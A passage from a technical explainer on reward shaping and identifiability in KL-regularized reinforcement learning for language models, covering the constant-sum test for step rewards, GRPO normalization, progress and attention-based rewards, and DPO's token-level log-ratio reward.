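In text generation, a token leads to only one next state, so redistribution can't change any reward that the model could receive. It matters when the transition probabilities change. If the coin in the example above lands on the first state 80% of the time, the reward of 1 in both cases still averages 1, but the other now averages 1.6. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward inferred from behavior in the first could have any expected value in the second. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that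 this problem doesn't appear in an analysis where rewards depend only on states and actions.

Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards share a soft-optimal policy exactly when they share a Boltzmann-rational policy, so the same class describes both. The Boltzmann-rational policy applies the exponential formula only to the current choice, using the ordinary action values, which assume the best possible choices later on. In the two-token example, the best continuation is worth ln 6 after a first A and 0 after a first B, so this policy writes A first with probability 6/7 ≈ 0.86, compared with 0.8 for the soft-optimal policy.

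These results assume finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends them to very general spaces, including continuous ones such as the steering angles of a car. The setting resembles text generation in having no discounting and a potential of zero after the last step, but its number of steps is fixed. The paper proves that two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal distribution over complete sequences of states and actions if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping and changes on events of probability zero.

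For example, a designer could add 100 to the reward for steering at exactly 12 degrees. A policy that spreads its probability smoothly over angles has probability zero of choosing exactly 12 degrees, so the bonus has no effect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that all soft-optimal policies assign probability zero to the same choices, so we can use any of them to identify those choices.

Something similar can happen with a finite vocabulary if π_ref gives some token zero probability. The soft-optimal policy then also gives that token zero probability, for any finite reward. Language models normally give every token nonzero probability, but if a developer removes unlikely tokens from the reference distribution, the rewards on those tokens no longer affect the soft-optimal policy.

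### The larger class for a hard optimum

We can infer much less about the reward from a hard optimum. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Even when we know exactly which actions are optimal in every state, many rewards remain possible. Skalse and colleagues describe these rewards for a fixed environment. Each state can have any value Ψ(s). The expected reward for each optimal action must then be exactly Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s')], and the expected reward for every other action can be anything lower.

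Each suboptimal action therefore adds a free number. In the two-token example, A is the only optimal first token and the only optimal token after A, while both tokens are equally good after B. We can choose three state values, as in the soft case, and also how much worse B is than A as a first token and after A. Five of the six numbers are therefore free, and the tie after B determines the sixth. If every state had a single best token, all six would be free within limits, because a small enough change to any reward would leave the best tokens the best. With 50,000 tokens and no ties, all 50,000 rewards in a state can vary within such limits, whereas the soft optimum leaves one free number per state.

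The earlier bonus of 1 for starting with A, which no later reward cancels, leaves AA the hard optimum but raises the soft-optimal probability of a first A from 0.80 to 0.92. A bonus of b for starting with B instead works against the best response and makes the soft-optimal probability of a first A 8/(8 + 2e^b).

| Bonus for starting with B | Hard-optimal response | Soft-optimal probability of a first A |
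|---|---|---|
| 0 | AA | 0.80 |
| 1 | AA | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | AA | 0.47 |
| 2 | BA or BB | 0.35 |

Any bonus changes the soft optimum, but the hard optimum stays the same until the bonus reaches ln 6 ≈ 1.79, the advantage of AA over the responses that start with B. With a bonus of 1.5, the soft-optimal policy starts with B more often than with A, even though AA still has the highest reward.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves every hard optimum, but it preserves the soft optimum only if the constant is 1 or the soft-optimal policy is the reference policy. Gleave and Toyer note that a constant above 1 tends to make the soft-optimal policy less random, while a constant below 1 tends to make it more random. They add that the soft advantages, Q − V, scale only approximately in proportion to the rewards.

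The example shows why the proportion isn't exact. After a first A, the action values of the two possible next tokens differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Doubling the rewards doubles this gap to 2.20, but it more than doubles the gap between the two first tokens, from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to ln 20 ≈ 3.00. This is because the value of a first A is a soft average over its continuations, and larger rewards bring that average closer to the value of the best continuation. A step reward that in effect rescales the outcome reward therefore makes the early choices more extreme as well as the final one.

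The size of the class depends on whether the gaps between action values can be recovered from the policy. The exponential formula never gives an action a probability of zero, so every gap can be recovered. Sparsemax falls between the soft and hard cases because it can give an action a probability of exactly zero. In the example, it gives B zero probability after a first A. The policy stays the same if the reward for that B falls by any amount or rises by up to 0.10, at which point the gap has narrowed from 1.10 to 1. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues generalizes Cao and colleagues' results to other regularizers and to environments with constraints.

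### What would single out one reward

Observing the same policy for longer can't narrow the class. A second policy can, if it is soft-optimal for the same reward under different conditions. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different transition rules or discount factors. Let the second agent have policy π̃, soft value ṽ and discount factor γ̃. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward, and setting the two formulas equal gives

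β log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) = γE[v(s')] − v(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] + ṽ(s),

where Ẽ averages over next states in the second environment. The left side is known from the two policies. The right side is linear in the unknown values v and ṽ. This makes nk equations for 2n unknowns, usually more than enough. If the environments are different enough, these equations determine the reward up to a single constant, added to every state and action.

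Cao and colleagues call two environments "different enough" if every solution to the same equations with zero on the left has a constant v or a constant ṽ. The two equations for r may also have no joint solution, in which case the two agents can't both be soft-optimal for the same reward. This can't happen with a single environment, because every positive policy is soft-optimal for some reward.

The two-token example shows how a second discount factor helps. All four rewards in the earlier table give a first A a probability of 0.8 when γ = 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward on the second token counts half as much when the model chooses the first, and the rewards no longer agree:

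| Reward | Probability of a first A, γ = 1 | Probability of a first A, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Early payment | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Early penalty | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Log-ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An observer who saw a 0.67 probability of choosing A first at γ = 0.5 could rule out every reward except the original. In general, the log-odds of choosing A first are ln 4 − (1 − γ)(v(A) − v(B)), where v is the soft value at γ = 1, so the observer can calculate v(A) − v(B) from the second policy.

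It doesn't reveal everything, because the early-payment and log-ratio rewards still agree. They differ only by 0.92 on both possible first tokens. An observer could also add a constant to the reward for every second token without changing either policy. This leaves two free constants instead of the one in the theorem. The theorem's condition fails here because the prompt never recurs and nothing connects the level of the first-token rewards to that of the second-token rewards. If responses varied in length, adding the same constant to every token would change the policy by favoring longer or shorter responses.

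The two environments also need to differ substantially. With discount factors of 1 and 0.99, the log-odds in the example differ by only about 0.014, and an error of 0.01 in measuring them would become an error of 1 in v(A) − v(B). Cao and colleagues note more generally that the method tolerates less error the closer the linear equations are to having extra solutions.

Another approach assumes that the reward for an action in a given state is the same at every time step. An agent with a deadline acts differently as the deadline approaches, so its policies at different times can serve as the conditions to compare. Kim and colleagues (2021) analyzed this for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. The approach requires that the agent can get from the starting state to any state, including the start itself, in some fixed number of steps. Text generation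 doesn't meet this requirement, because the model can't return to the prompt after writing a token. The assumption also rules out no rewards for text, since each state occurs at only one time step.

All of these methods assume that the observer knows β, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. When β is known, the policy determines the scale of the reward. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Amin and Singh (2016) on hard-optimal agents, where even several well-chosen environments leave the scale undetermined.

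A designer can also narrow the class by restricting the form of the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few known features where only the weights are unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the same changes to the weights preserve the soft optimum whatever the current weights are. For text and a single prompt, these are the changes that add the same amount to the total reward of every response.

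In the two-token example, suppose one feature counts a first A and another counts any token that follows a first A. Both features total 1 for AA and AB and 0 for BA and BB. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 therefore leaves every sequence's total reward unchanged, and is the same as shaping with Φ(A) = 1 or −1. If the second feature instead counts an A in the second position, no such change exists, and the policy determines both weights. Under that condition, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The weights are unique only among rewards of the assumed form, so they can match the reward behind the demonstrations only if that reward has this form.

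## Checking a proposed step reward

A designer can check proposed step rewards by summing them over each complete response. For text generation with γ = 1, adding the step rewards to the original reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged if and only if, for each prompt, this sum is the same for every complete response that π_ref can produce. The sum may differ between prompts, because the policy doesn't choose the prompt.

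### The constant-sum test

Let F(x, y) be the sum of the added rewards over the response y. Training now maximizes the expected value of R + F minus the KL penalty, so the new soft optimum is

π_new(y|x) = π*(y|x) · exp(F(x, y)/β) / C(x),

where C(x) makes the probabilities add to 1. The splitting argument of Adamczyk and colleagues gives the same formula, with the old optimum π* as the reference policy for the added reward. If F is the same for every response, the exponential cancels against C(x) and the policy stays the same. Conversely, if π_new equals π*, then exp(F/β) must equal C(x) for every response that π* can produce. Those are the responses that π_ref can produce, so F is constant over them.

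Only the total step rewards matter, so the test also covers rewards that a trainer computes after seeing the whole response. The test assumes that the model's own tokens alone determine the text, which is false when tools return unpredictable results.

A step reward that fails the test changes the odds of response y against response y' by a factor of exp((F(x, y) − F(x, y'))/β). Let w be the gap between the largest and smallest values of F for a prompt. The log-probability of a response can change by at most w/β. The original objective J falls by at most w, because the new optimum maximizes J plus the average of F, and that average can't rise by more than w. The twelvefold change in odds calculated earlier, from a gap of 0.01 at β = 0.004, therefore lowers J by at most 0.01.

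To test an implementation, a developer can sample several responses to the same prompt, including some that hit the length limit. For each response, the developer subtracts the outcome reward from the sum of all rewards the trainer used, excluding the KL penalty. The results should vary by much less than β across responses. At β = 0.004, a variation of 0.0004 between two responses changes their relative odds by about 10%. This test can reveal a failure, but it can't prove that every response would pass.

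### Why the potential-based form is not enough

On a tree of prefixes, every step reward that depends only on the text so far is a difference of potentials. Each prefix has only one history, so a designer can define Φ(s) as the sum of the added rewards between the prompt and s. The reward for moving from s to s' is then Φ(s') − Φ(s). For example, a bonus of 0.1 per token has a potential of 0.1 times the number of tokens so far. This bonus favors long responses even though it is potential-based, and it violates only the terminal condition, because responses of different lengths end with different potentials. The designer therefore has to check that all complete responses to a prompt end with the same potential.

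The terminal condition is easy to overlook in a proof. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's progress scores as potentials for an agent in a grid world. Its proof that the scores can't change the set of optimal policies, however wrong they are, drops the final potential because γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows. But if an episode ends after two steps, the remaining term is γ²Φ(s_2), which is zero only if the final state's potential is zero.

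The problem appears in the numerical check by Hounwanou and colleagues. An agent needs two forward moves to reach the goal, the second move earns 1, and γ = 0.9, so the best return is 0.9. If the potential were 0 at the goal and 1 everywhere else, shaping would lower the best return to −0.10. They report 0.71, which is the value if the potential is also 1 at the goal.

The best policy stayed the same for all four potentials tested, but some bounded potentials would change it, contrary to the theorem. Suppose the goal has potential −2 and every other position has 0. Reaching the goal is then worth −0.72. The agent can also return to the start for a penalty of 0.1, and alternating forever between one step forward and a return is worth −0.47, so the best policy under the shaped reward never reaches the goal. The actual scores lie between 0 and a positive constant, so they can't produce this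 particular case.

A second gap appears when the subgoal changes. The potential measures progress toward the current subgoal, but the shaping term scores the states before and after a step against the old subgoal, even if the step changed it. Suppose the agent picks up a key, which completes one subgoal with a score of 1, and its score on the next subgoal is 0.1. The agent has received credit for a score of 1, but the next step subtracts only 0.1, so it keeps the difference as a bonus even if the completed subgoal was useless. Using the new subgoal's score for the new state would fix this. Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off in their training experiment to save computation, so the experiment doesn't test either problem.

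### Truncation, discounting and unequal bonuses

The two-token example shows how much such errors matter. As before, β = 1, the reference is uniform, and the soft-optimal policy writes A first with probability 0.80 and the full response AA with probability 0.60.

| Added rewards | Sum for AA, AB, BA, BB | Probability of a first A | Probability of AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(A) = 1, shaped correctly | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
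| Φ(A) = 1, never subtracted | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Φ(A) = 1, shaped with γ = 0.9 | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Potential equal to R at the end | 1.79, 0.69, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Bonus of 1 for using A at least once | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Bonus of 1 for every A | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The error in the second row can occur when a response reaches the length limit. If the code sets the potential to zero only after an end token, a truncated response keeps the potential of its last prefix. Suppose Φ estimates the chance of a correct final answer. A finished wrong answer loses all the step reward it accumulated, while an unfinished response with Φ = 0.7 keeps 0.7. Both have an outcome reward of 0, but at β = 0.1 this difference multiplies the odds of the unfinished response relative to the finished one by e⁷, or about 1,100. Subtracting the remaining potential whenever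 generation stops, for any reason, fixes the error.

The third row uses a discount factor in the shaping term but not in the objective. A first A then earns 0.9 and the next token loses 1. In general, if Φ is zero at the end, the added rewards sum to

−Φ(x) − (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})].

The first term is constant for a given prompt, but the second depends on the response. It penalizes the model at every token where the potential is positive, so it penalizes promising prefixes more than hopeless ones. With γ = 0.99, a 500-token response whose potential averages 0.5 loses about 2.5, which is more than it would earn for a correct answer if that reward is 1. To avoid this penalty, shaping has to use the same discount factor as the objective.

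The last two rows are ordinary bonuses. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reward functions written by language models, which often contain such bonuses. They point out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which behavior is best, and that a bonus on every step can favor longer episodes. They don't claim that these rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

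Rewards without this guarantee can still be useful, because having the right optimum does little for an agent that rarely reaches the goal. In a grid task where an agent must find a key and open a door, agents trained on the original reward alone succeeded 2.3% of the time. Success reached 97.6% after Wang and colleagues used diagnostics from short training runs to revise the generated rewards.

### Step rewards in proportion to the outcome

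The fourth row counts the outcome twice, which is the same as halving β. A general rule follows from the formula for the soft optimum. Suppose the added rewards sum to αR(x, y) + c(x), where c depends only on the prompt and α is above −1. The total reward is then (1 + α)R plus a constant, and

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((1 + α)R(x, y)/β).

This is the soft optimum for the original reward with β replaced by β/(1 + α). With α = −0.5, the effective β doubles. At α = −1, the added rewards cancel the outcome reward and the optimum is π_ref.

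Multiplying β by 1 + α restores the original optimum, as does dividing the total reward by 1 + α. A developer who doesn't know α can find it by plotting F against R for sampled responses to one prompt and taking the slope, provided the points lie on a straight line. If they don't, no single change in β will restore the original optimum. This happens, for example, when the step rewards sum to the score of a second reward model, whose errors then enter the objective with weight α.

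Some trainers adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. This adjustment cancels the effect of a constant α, because β changes by the same factor as the reward.

### Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation

GRPO, a common algorithm for reasoning training, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation σ(x). Subtracting an average that is fixed for the prompt doesn't change the optimum. Dividing by σ(x) rescales the gaps between rewards, so if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO, the prompt's effective KL coefficient is βσ(x).

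If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the standard deviation of the reward is σ(x) = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of success. With β = 0.004, the effective coefficient is 0.002 for a prompt the model solves half the time, 0.0012 at a success rate of 90% or 10%, and 0.0004 at 99% or 1%. The KL penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on the easiest and hardest prompts. These coefficients also change during training, because σ(x) depends on the current policy.

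Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation under the reference policy stops the soft optimum from reflecting differences in reward scale between prompts. In the two-token example, that standard deviation is 0.73 under the uniform reference policy. Suppose a second prompt has the same rewards, all ten times smaller. Without normalization, the soft optimum writes A first with probability 0.80 for the first prompt and 0.53 for the second. With normalization, the probability is 0.88 for both.

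If the added rewards sum to αR plus a constant, they multiply the standard deviation of the total reward by 1 + α. Normalizing the total rewards divides by that standard deviation and cancels the factor, so the β/(1 + α) rule doesn't apply. If the trainer instead subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, the division scales both equally, and β still sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

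### Progress rewards

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each reasoning step for the change it makes in the chance of a correct answer. They estimate that chance with a separate model, the prover μ, which continues the solution from the text so far. Let V^μ(s) be the prover's success rate from state s. A step from s to s' earns

A^μ = V^μ(s') − V^μ(s).

The potential is the prover's success rate, which at the end of a response equals the outcome reward, 1 or 0. Over a complete response, these rewards therefore telescope to R(x, y) − V^μ(x). If a trainer added α times these rewards to the outcome reward and summed them in the usual way, the soft optimum would be the one for β/(1 + α) with any prover, though the prover could affect how fast the model learns.

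Setlur and colleagues don't sum them in the usual way. Their update multiplies the gradient of a step's log-probability by

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where Q^π is the trained policy's own chance of success after the step. Only the current step's progress appears, and progress on later steps does not. This follows from their objective, which averages the progress rewards over states visited by the previous policy and ignores how the current step changes which states come later. With later progress included, the expected weight would be (1 + α)Q^π minus a term that doesn't depend on the step, so the prover would drop out of the expected gradient.

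The β/(1 + α) rule therefore doesn't apply to their method in general. With a KL penalty that counts in full on later steps, their update stops changing the policy when

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q̃^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a))/β),

where Q̃^π is the outcome value minus the later penalties. At the last step, this agrees with the rule. Earlier steps depend on the prover, as the two-token example shows with α = 1:

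| Prover's second token | Probability of a first A, current progress only | Probability of a first A, progress summed |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Always B | 0.88 | 0.95 |

A prover that is always the current policy does satisfy the rule. The progress term then multiplies the gradient of the outcome reward by 1 + α, which Setlur and colleagues describe as the same update as training on outcomes alone. With a KL penalty, adding the progress term is instead the same as dividing β by 1 + α.

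The prover is meant to matter because it guides exploration. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere, so with either, most steps show no progress. The best prover distinguishes the policy's good steps from its bad ones. In a toy task, the policy had to produce a hidden five-token sequence within a string of ten tokens. Training with a suitable prover reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Provers outside an intermediate range of strength gave little help.

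Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier on more than 300,000 partial math solutions to predict success rates, estimating each rate from 20 sampled continuations. They used it to train Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, with α = 5 and α = 3 respectively and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one over their starting checkpoints, and was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone. The smaller model also reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The weaker of the two provers tested worked better for both models.

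If the trainer had summed the progress rewards, the effective β would have been about 0.00017 and 0.00025. This would have barely changed how often the soft optimum is correct, because even at β = 0.001 it favors a correct answer over a wrong one by a factor of e^1000 relative to the reference model.

The current-step update can have a larger effect on the choice between correct solutions. Suppose two steps are equally good for the policy, but the prover succeeds 1 percentage point more often after the first. When the smaller model's update stops changing the policy, the odds favor the first step by a factor of e^50. A fully trained model could therefore lose most of the variety in its solutions.

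Setlur and colleagues found more variety within the 10,000 updates they ran. When they sampled up to 128 answers per problem, the smaller model produced a correct one more often after training with progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone. With 64 or more samples, the model trained on outcome rewards alone did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. The learning rate was 10⁻⁷, so training may have stopped far from the policy that the formula describes.

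They also tried rewarding each step with the strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate, and the resulting models only rephrased the question. When a trainer sums these rewards, each harmless restatement adds nearly the full success rate again, so the total grows with the number of steps and the reward fails the test.

### Attention-based redistribution

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides a reward model's score among the tokens of a response. Each token's share is proportional to the attention it receives when the reward model computes the score, and the shares sum to 1. The paper contains two versions of the formula, which affect the optimal policy differently.

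The first version adds the shares to the outcome reward. For a score of r, the shares add another r, so the total is 2r, which has the same effect as halving β. Chan and colleagues claim that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the shares are differences of a potential. But their potential rises from near zero to r, which violates the terminal condition. Their conclusion still holds when training maximizes reward alone, but not with a fixed KL penalty.

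The potential also depends on text that the model hasn't written yet, because both the score and the attention weights come from the finished response. Two responses that begin with the same token can therefore get different rewards for that token, which can't happen when the potential is defined on prefixes. The constant-sum test avoids this problem because it uses only totals.

The second version multiplies the shares by a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the outcome reward by 1 minus that weight. The total is then r for every weight, so this version passes. This includes a weight of 1, where the shares replace the outcome reward entirely, although Chan and colleagues say that their guarantee would not hold there. They used this total in their experiments. They also adjusted β to keep the KL near a target, which would have corrected for a doubled reward anyway.

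Reward schemes with the same soft optimum gave different results in training. On positive movie reviews, the average reward during training was 8.32 with attention-based shares, 7.21 with the whole reward at the end and 6.60 with equal shares for every token. On single-turn dialogue, the averages were 6.55, 5.78 and 6.44, in the same order. On summarization, the results were too close to separate. When the movie reviews had to be longer, training with the whole reward at the end often became unstable, while every method that spread the reward remained stable.

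*SCAR* (2025) repeats the claim that attention-based credit preserves the optimum through potential-based shaping. Its own method uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory, which divide a total according to each part's average marginal contribution. These values sum to the full response's score minus an empty response's score. They pass the test if they replace the outcome reward, but adding them to it counts the outcome twice.

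### Redistribution by score increments

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) runs the reward model on every prefix of a response and rewards each token with the resulting change in score. These increments replace the outcome reward and sum to R(x, y) minus the score of the prompt alone. *RED* also allows a mixture of increments and outcome reward. If the increments have weight b, the total is R(x, y) minus b times the prompt's score. Every mixture passes the check because the prompt's score doesn't depend on the response.

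The paper gives two reasons for the invariance. The first is that the total reward changes only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This is the constant-sum test, and it is correct. The second is that the increments are potential-based shaping with the reward model's score as the potential. This works only if the potential drops to zero at the end, so that the last token's reward is the outcome minus the score of the prefix before it. The proof in the appendix omits the zero-potential condition. A developer who followed its formula literally, keeping the outcome reward and using the final score as the last potential, would count the outcome twice.

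A token-level formula in the same appendix is also wrong in general. It makes a token's probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(increment/β), but omits the soft value of what follows. In the two-token example, if a reward model scores the prefix A at 1 and the prefix B at 0, the formula gives A a probability of 0.73 as the first token instead of 0.80. The formula would be correct if the prefix scores equaled the soft values, which are ln 4 and 0. The error doesn't affect the argument from totals.

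Li and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train LLaMA-7B to answer questions. They tested three ways of giving the same score as a reward, then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward during training | Average reward-model score | Wins according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 1.455 | 33.5% |
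| Attention-based shares | −0.428 | 28.5% |
| Score increments | 3.475 | 59.5% |

All three rewards have the same total, so they have the same soft optimum, and the differences in results come from training. Splitting the score by attention worked worse here than giving the whole score at the end, while Chan and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward except the last, and subtracted the sum of that noise from the last token's reward. This leaves every total reward unchanged, so no amount of noise changes the soft optimum. When the noise was about as large as the normal variation between token rewards, training with increments still beat training with the whole score at the end.

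Passing the test doesn't ensure that training ends with an equally safe model. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO, using separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Redistributing both scores raised the average helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44% to 37%. In the four PPO comparisons, redistribution reduced the average harm score.

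### Meta-learned shaping

Chu's learned shaping term fails the test because its potential can take any value at the end of a response. Its training objective also makes that failure hard to avoid. A small network takes representations of the prompt and the full response and outputs one number, which is multiplied by 0.3 and added to the reward model's score. Before reinforcement learning, the network is trained to widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. A term with a constant sum would add the same number to both and leave the gap unchanged, so the network can reduce that part of its loss only by breaking the invariance that Chu claims.

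A second part of the loss is meant to preserve invariance by keeping the term close to potential-based form. An exact calculation of the distance from that form would always give zero, because any function of a complete response can be written in that form on a tree of prefixes by setting the last potential to the function's value and all earlier ones to zero. Chu reports a final loss of 0.0034 and concludes that the effect on the policy is negligible, but the loss doesn't measure how much the totals vary between responses.

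The theorem also allows any discount factor between 0 and 1, but the training objective has no discount. A discount factor below 1 would leave the response-dependent sum from the third row of the earlier table, even if the potential were zero at every ending.

Even if the shaping term passed the test, it could still reduce expected performance. Chu argues that it can't, because it preserves the optimum. But a fully trained model would then gain nothing from the term, and a partly trained one could do better or worse, as happened with attention-based shares in different experiments.

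In Chu's experiments, the term raised GRPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and its accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 44.5% to 53.4%. The network was trained on preference pairs, so it could have improved the objective by acting as a second reward model. These gains can't show that the model learned the original objective faster, because the shaped reward has a different optimum.

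## Reading token-level rewards out of a preference-trained model

Preference pairs can also train a policy directly, without a reward model. Comparing the trained policy's token probabilities with the reference model's then gives every token a log-ratio reward, β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), even though people judged only complete responses. Under ideal conditions, this reward has the same soft optimum as the reward behind the preferences, but it doesn't show which tokens that original reward was attached to.

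### Direct preference optimization

Standard RLHF fits a reward model before it trains the policy. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y to response y' with probability

σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 gives 75%. Developers pick the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable.

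Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two stages. It starts from the formula for the reward in terms of its soft optimum, R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and the probability of preferring y to y' becomes

σ(β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))).

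DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training is then ordinary classification, and the model doesn't have to generate any text.

In the two-token example, people would choose AA over AB 75% of the time, AA over BA 86% of the time and AB over BA 67% of the time. The soft-optimal policy matches these figures. For instance, it gives AA three times the probability of AB, and σ(ln 3) = 0.75.

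Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Every token in a response gets the same weight. If the two responses begin with the same tokens, the updates for those tokens cancel. DPO can therefore learn about a token only from pairs whose responses differ at that token, or by generalizing from similar text.

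DPO and standard RLHF have the same optimum when they fit the same reward, but they can produce different policies. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two on movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

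### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

*Direct Preference Optimization* calls two rewards for complete responses equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that R(x, y) − R'(x, y) = f(x). Equivalent rewards produce the same preferences because f(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. By the constant-sum test, they also have the same soft optimum. Preference data therefore determines the reward up to a function of the prompt, which doesn't affect the soft optimum.

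If π_ref gives every response positive probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This reward has Z(x) = 1, or equivalently, the soft value of the prompt is zero. In the example, subtracting V(x) = ln 2.5 from the outcome rewards gives 0.875 for AA, −0.223 for AB and −0.916 for BA and BB.

### From responses to tokens

In this form, DPO treats a response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) derives the same loss for a sequence of tokens, each with its own reward r(s, a). The derivation assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the sum of the token rewards.

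They first invert the soft Bellman equations, as Cao and colleagues did. The log-ratio is Q(s, a) − V(s), which for text with γ = 1 means that

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s).

Summing the log-ratios over a complete response cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves the total reward minus V(x). Two responses to the same prompt share V(x), so it cancels from the comparison, as Z(x) did. The result is the DPO loss, with each response's log-ratio written as a sum over its tokens.

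The table checks the token-level identity in the example, where the original reward arrives with the last token.

| Token | r | V(s') | V(s) | r + V(s') − V(s) | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 1.386 | 0.916 | 0.470 | ln(0.8/0.5) |
| B first | 0 | 0 | 0.916 | −0.916 | ln(0.2/0.5) |
| A after A | 1.792 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.405 | ln(0.75/0.5) |
| B after A | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 | −0.693 | ln(0.25/0.5) |
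| A or B after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ln(0.5/0.5) |

With an outcome reward, the log-ratio of every token except the last is the change in soft value. The progress reward of Setlur and colleagues has the same form, but uses a prover's success rate instead of the soft value.

The identity predates its use for language models. Watson, Huang and Heess derived it in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) for agents that learn from demonstrations. They fit a policy to an expert's actions, then improve it further using the log-ratio as a "coherent" reward. They credit similar inversions to Cao and colleagues and to Jacq and colleagues (2019). Scherer, Watson and colleagues apply the same formula to robot control in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026).

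The derivation also shows that the likeliest continuation under π* is the one a reward-guided search would choose. Suppose the search looks several tokens ahead and scores each continuation by its rewards, plus β log π_ref for each token, plus the soft value of the state it reaches. By the identity, this score equals V(s) plus β times the log-probability of the continuation under π*, where s is the state at the start of the search. V(s) is the same for every continuation, so the likeliest one scores highest. When Rafailov and colleagues applied beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, to DPO-trained summarizers, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they attribute to overoptimization of the learned reward.

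### The reward with zero soft value everywhere

As noted earlier, the log-ratio reward has a soft value of zero in every state. To see why, start at the last token, where nothing follows and Q equals the reward. The soft value is then

β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) = β log Σ_a π*(a|s) = β log 1 = 0.

One token earlier, the value of the next state is zero, so Q again equals the reward and the same calculation applies. Repeating this back to the prompt gives a value of zero at every state.

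The next state's value is always zero, so discounting it changes nothing. Optimizing each token alone, with its own KL penalty, gives π* under any discount factor. Other rewards in the class lack this property. For example, the original outcome reward is zero for the first token, so a policy that ignores everything later would choose A and B equally often, instead of A 80% of the time and B 20%.

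This holds only with the KL penalty. Suppose the outcome rewards were ln 3 for both AA and AB, ln 4 for BA and 0 for BB. The first token's log-ratio would be 0.087 for A and −0.095 for B. Without the penalty, a learner that maximized each token's log-ratio separately would start with A, although BA has the highest total. To choose BA, it would have to look ahead to the 0.470 available for an A after B.

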